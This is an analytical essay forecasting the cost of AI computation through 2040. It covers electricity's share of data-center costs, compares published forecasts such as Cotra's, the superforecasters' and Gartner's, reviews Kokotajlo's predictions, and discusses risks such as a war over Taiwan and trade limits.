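On May 8, 2025, Altman told a US Senate committee that the cost of AI would eventually "converge to the cost of energy". City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market think tank Manhattan Institute, supports this with the rule of thumb that every $100 billion spent on new data centers leads to about $100 billion spent on power over ten years. At Epoch AI's prices, $100 billion builds about 2.3 gigawatts of data centers, whose electricity costs about $13 billion over a decade. Bernstein's figures would give an electricity cost of less than $30 billion, even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and full power around the clock.

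Current trends raise the energy share slowly. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, energy efficiency grows 40% a year and the price of electricity stays constant, the share rises from 7% in 2026 to 9% in 2030, 12% in 2035 and 15% in 2040. It wouldn't reach half until the late 2060s.

The projected energy share depends heavily on how quickly chips become more efficient. If the computation they do per kilowatt-hour grew by only 26% a year, the formula would put the energy share at 44% in 2040. That would require the price of chips per watt to fall about tenfold. Epoch AI finds that the number of watts per dollar spent on AI chips has stayed roughly flat, and if that continued, the energy share would hardly change.

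Buildings are a bigger obstacle to convergence. At the prices in Epoch AI's data center hub, the building, cooling and power equipment for a gigawatt of servers cost $1.8 billion a year, three times the electricity bill. Even if the servers were free, energy would be only about a quarter of the remaining cost. Altman's claim therefore depends on robots building the data centers.

Several things would have to change together for energy to become the main cost. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it. The figures leave out upkeep, wages and taxes.

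| Change | Yearly cost per gigawatt | Energy share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.6 billion | 6% |
| Nvidia sells its chips at cost | $6.9 billion | 9% |
| Computing equipment lasts ten years | $5.3 billion | 11% |
| Computing equipment becomes ten times cheaper per watt | $2.7 billion | 22% |
| Buildings and their equipment also become ten times cheaper | $1.1 billion | 56% |

The second row assumes that Nvidia keeps 80% of a chip's price. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's real margin is probably lower, because it sells most Blackwell chips as part of larger systems, so the saving in that row is a maximum. The fourth row shows the result by 2040 if the value for money of chips kept improving by 49% a year while their efficiency improved by only 26%.

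For a data center like the one in the last row, electricity at a tenth of the price would cut the cost of computing by half. On the grid, a tenfold fall in solar costs lowers the delivered price of electricity by only 27%, but that would still cut the cost of computing by 15%, compared with 1.9% today. If electricity became ten times cheaper, electricity's share of the cost would drop back to 11%, and energy would no longer be the main cost.

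### Published projections of computing costs

Two earlier long-range forecasts fall on either side of the middle case. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast the price of computation to help predict when AI would transform the economy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in a tournament that included 31 or 32 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the two. Cotra expected the price to halve every 2.5 years, and the superforecasters every 4.1 years. From 2026 to 2040, the price would fall 49-fold at Cotra's rate and 11-fold at the superforecasters' rate. The superforecasters' most cautious forecast, a halving every 7.5 years, gives a 3.6-fold fall, slightly less than in the slow case.

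The two forecasts cover slightly different things. Cotra counted gains specific to machine learning, such as better use of on-chip memory, while the tournament asked about widely used processors. Hadshar notes that by 2023, chips already provided more computation per dollar than either Cotra or the superforecasters had predicted for the mid-2020s, and the superforecasters were further off.

Cotra's largest error in the 2020 forecast was about algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation but expected algorithms to improve by only 30% a year, when the measured rate was 200%. Cotra had spent less time on that input than on any other main part of the forecast and relied mostly on one study of image recognition. Algorithms also affect the cost of a fixed level of ability more than any other input, so the middle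 case could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It could instead overestimate progress, though, because measured progress is fastest on hard tasks, and an ability that is hard today will be easy by 2040.

Google DeepMind researchers give a much more optimistic projection than the middle case. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply 1.5-fold yearly progress in hardware by threefold yearly progress in algorithms and round the result down to fourfold. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, compared with about $18,000 in the fast case, $1.9 million in the middle case and $63 million in the slow case. The researchers acknowledge that the trends might last only five more years, which would bring the cost down to about $1 million before progress slowed.

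Gartner (2026), a business research firm, predicts that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost its provider over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. The cost would fall at least 1.6-fold a year, slightly faster than the cost per computation does in the fast case. But part of this fall would come from keeping chips busier and moving some work onto users' own devices, and these changes can't keep producing savings for 15 years. Gartner also expects providers to keep some of the savings.

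### The frontier bill

Spending on frontier models rises in all three cases, because companies choose how much to spend and have so far spent more each year. Users who only rent the newest models also face larger bills, because agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. In a second forecast, Gartner (2026) expects the cost of the AI behind each automated workflow to rise more than fivefold through 2028.

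If the cost of a frontier training run kept growing at its recent pace of 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion in 2031, so growth will almost certainly slow before then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers continued exponential growth in computing, data and algorithms technically feasible until around 2030 and says experts disagree about what happens afterward. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time needed to build it. These longer build times would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

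Forecasters have found spending even harder to predict than prices. The superforecasters expected the largest AI experiment to use $35 million of computing in 2024 and that figure to double every 8.4 years, which would put it at about $130 million in 2040. Grok 4 already cost almost four times that much in 2025. Cotra expected a company to be willing to spend around $100 billion on a single run in 2040. With computation 22 times cheaper, $100 billion would buy about 4,500 times as much as Grok 4 used.

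### Kokotajlo's other cost forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo's prediction that computation would become 100 times cheaper between 2021 and 2040 is on schedule. By Epoch AI's figures, the gain from the A100 to the GB300 was 3.6-fold, which is 28% of the way to 100 on a logarithmic scale, and 26% of the period has passed. The middle case would bring the total gain to about 80-fold by 2040.

Training runs are far ahead of Kokotajlo's forecast, which was for a model trained with 100,000 times the computation of GPT-3, or about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, by 2040. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will have enough Blackwell chips in 2026 to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 13,000 times the computation of GPT-3, and Kokotajlo's figure is only 7.5 times larger. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla and Edelman expected training runs to grow more slowly than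 fivefold a year but still to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade.

Such a run would cost close to what Kokotajlo's numbers imply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $2.1 million. Using 100,000 times as much computation, at a hundredth of the price per unit, would cost $2.1 billion, which frontier companies can already afford.

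*Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that the price of matching GPT-3's score on a benchmark fell a thousandfold, from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 6 cents in late 2024. At 6 cents, a dollar buys about 128,000 short replies. Kokotajlo predicted this fall for models of GPT-3's size, but much of it came from smaller models that match GPT-3's performance.

Kokotajlo also expected the largest models to cost only a bit more to run than GPT-3 did in 2021, but per token they cost less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, one of the leading models of early 2026, has a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis estimates that people running agents pay an average of 99 cents per million tokens, because over 90% of what agents send is text the model has already processed, for which Anthropic charges much less. Companies rarely publish the size of their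 models, so outsiders can't check whether any is close to 1,000 times as large as GPT-3.

There has been the least progress toward the two predictions about energy. The average American electricity price is slightly higher in real terms than before the pandemic, and electricity is still a small part of the cost of running the largest models.

### What could break the projection

A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of new chips. The superforecasters gave this as a reason prices might fall more slowly. Epoch AI explains that replacing the lost production would take years because most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. If a war set the industry back five years in hardware and efficiency, the cost per computation in the middle case would fall sevenfold by 2040 instead of 22-fold.

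Trade limits would divide the market, so computation could become ten times cheaper in the United States but not in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Prices in China therefore depend partly on how strictly the United States enforces these limits.

An investment slump would at first make computing cheaper, because owners would cut the rent on chips they already own. After a few years, the slump would probably slow the fall in costs. Chip designers fund new generations from sales of the current one, and algorithms improve partly because companies keep hiring researchers and running more experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses estimates that the sector's research and engineering staff has grown about 23% a year and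 its spending on computing 3.7-fold a year. If both stopped growing, even the middle case's 1.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms might be too high.

AI could also speed up research. If it doubled the pace of progress in chips and algorithms from 2030 onward, computation in the middle case would be 195 times cheaper by 2040, and the cost at fixed ability would be about 3.3 million times lower, close to the fast case. New chips still need new factories, so progress in hardware would probably speed up less than progress in algorithms. Faster energy research would add little, since even free electricity would lower the cost of that computation by only another 14%.

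A much larger acceleration would be a singularity, which Kokotajlo's forecast excludes. In their podcast, Sevilla and Edelman extended current trends year by year until one of them said "my forecasting fails" by 2040.
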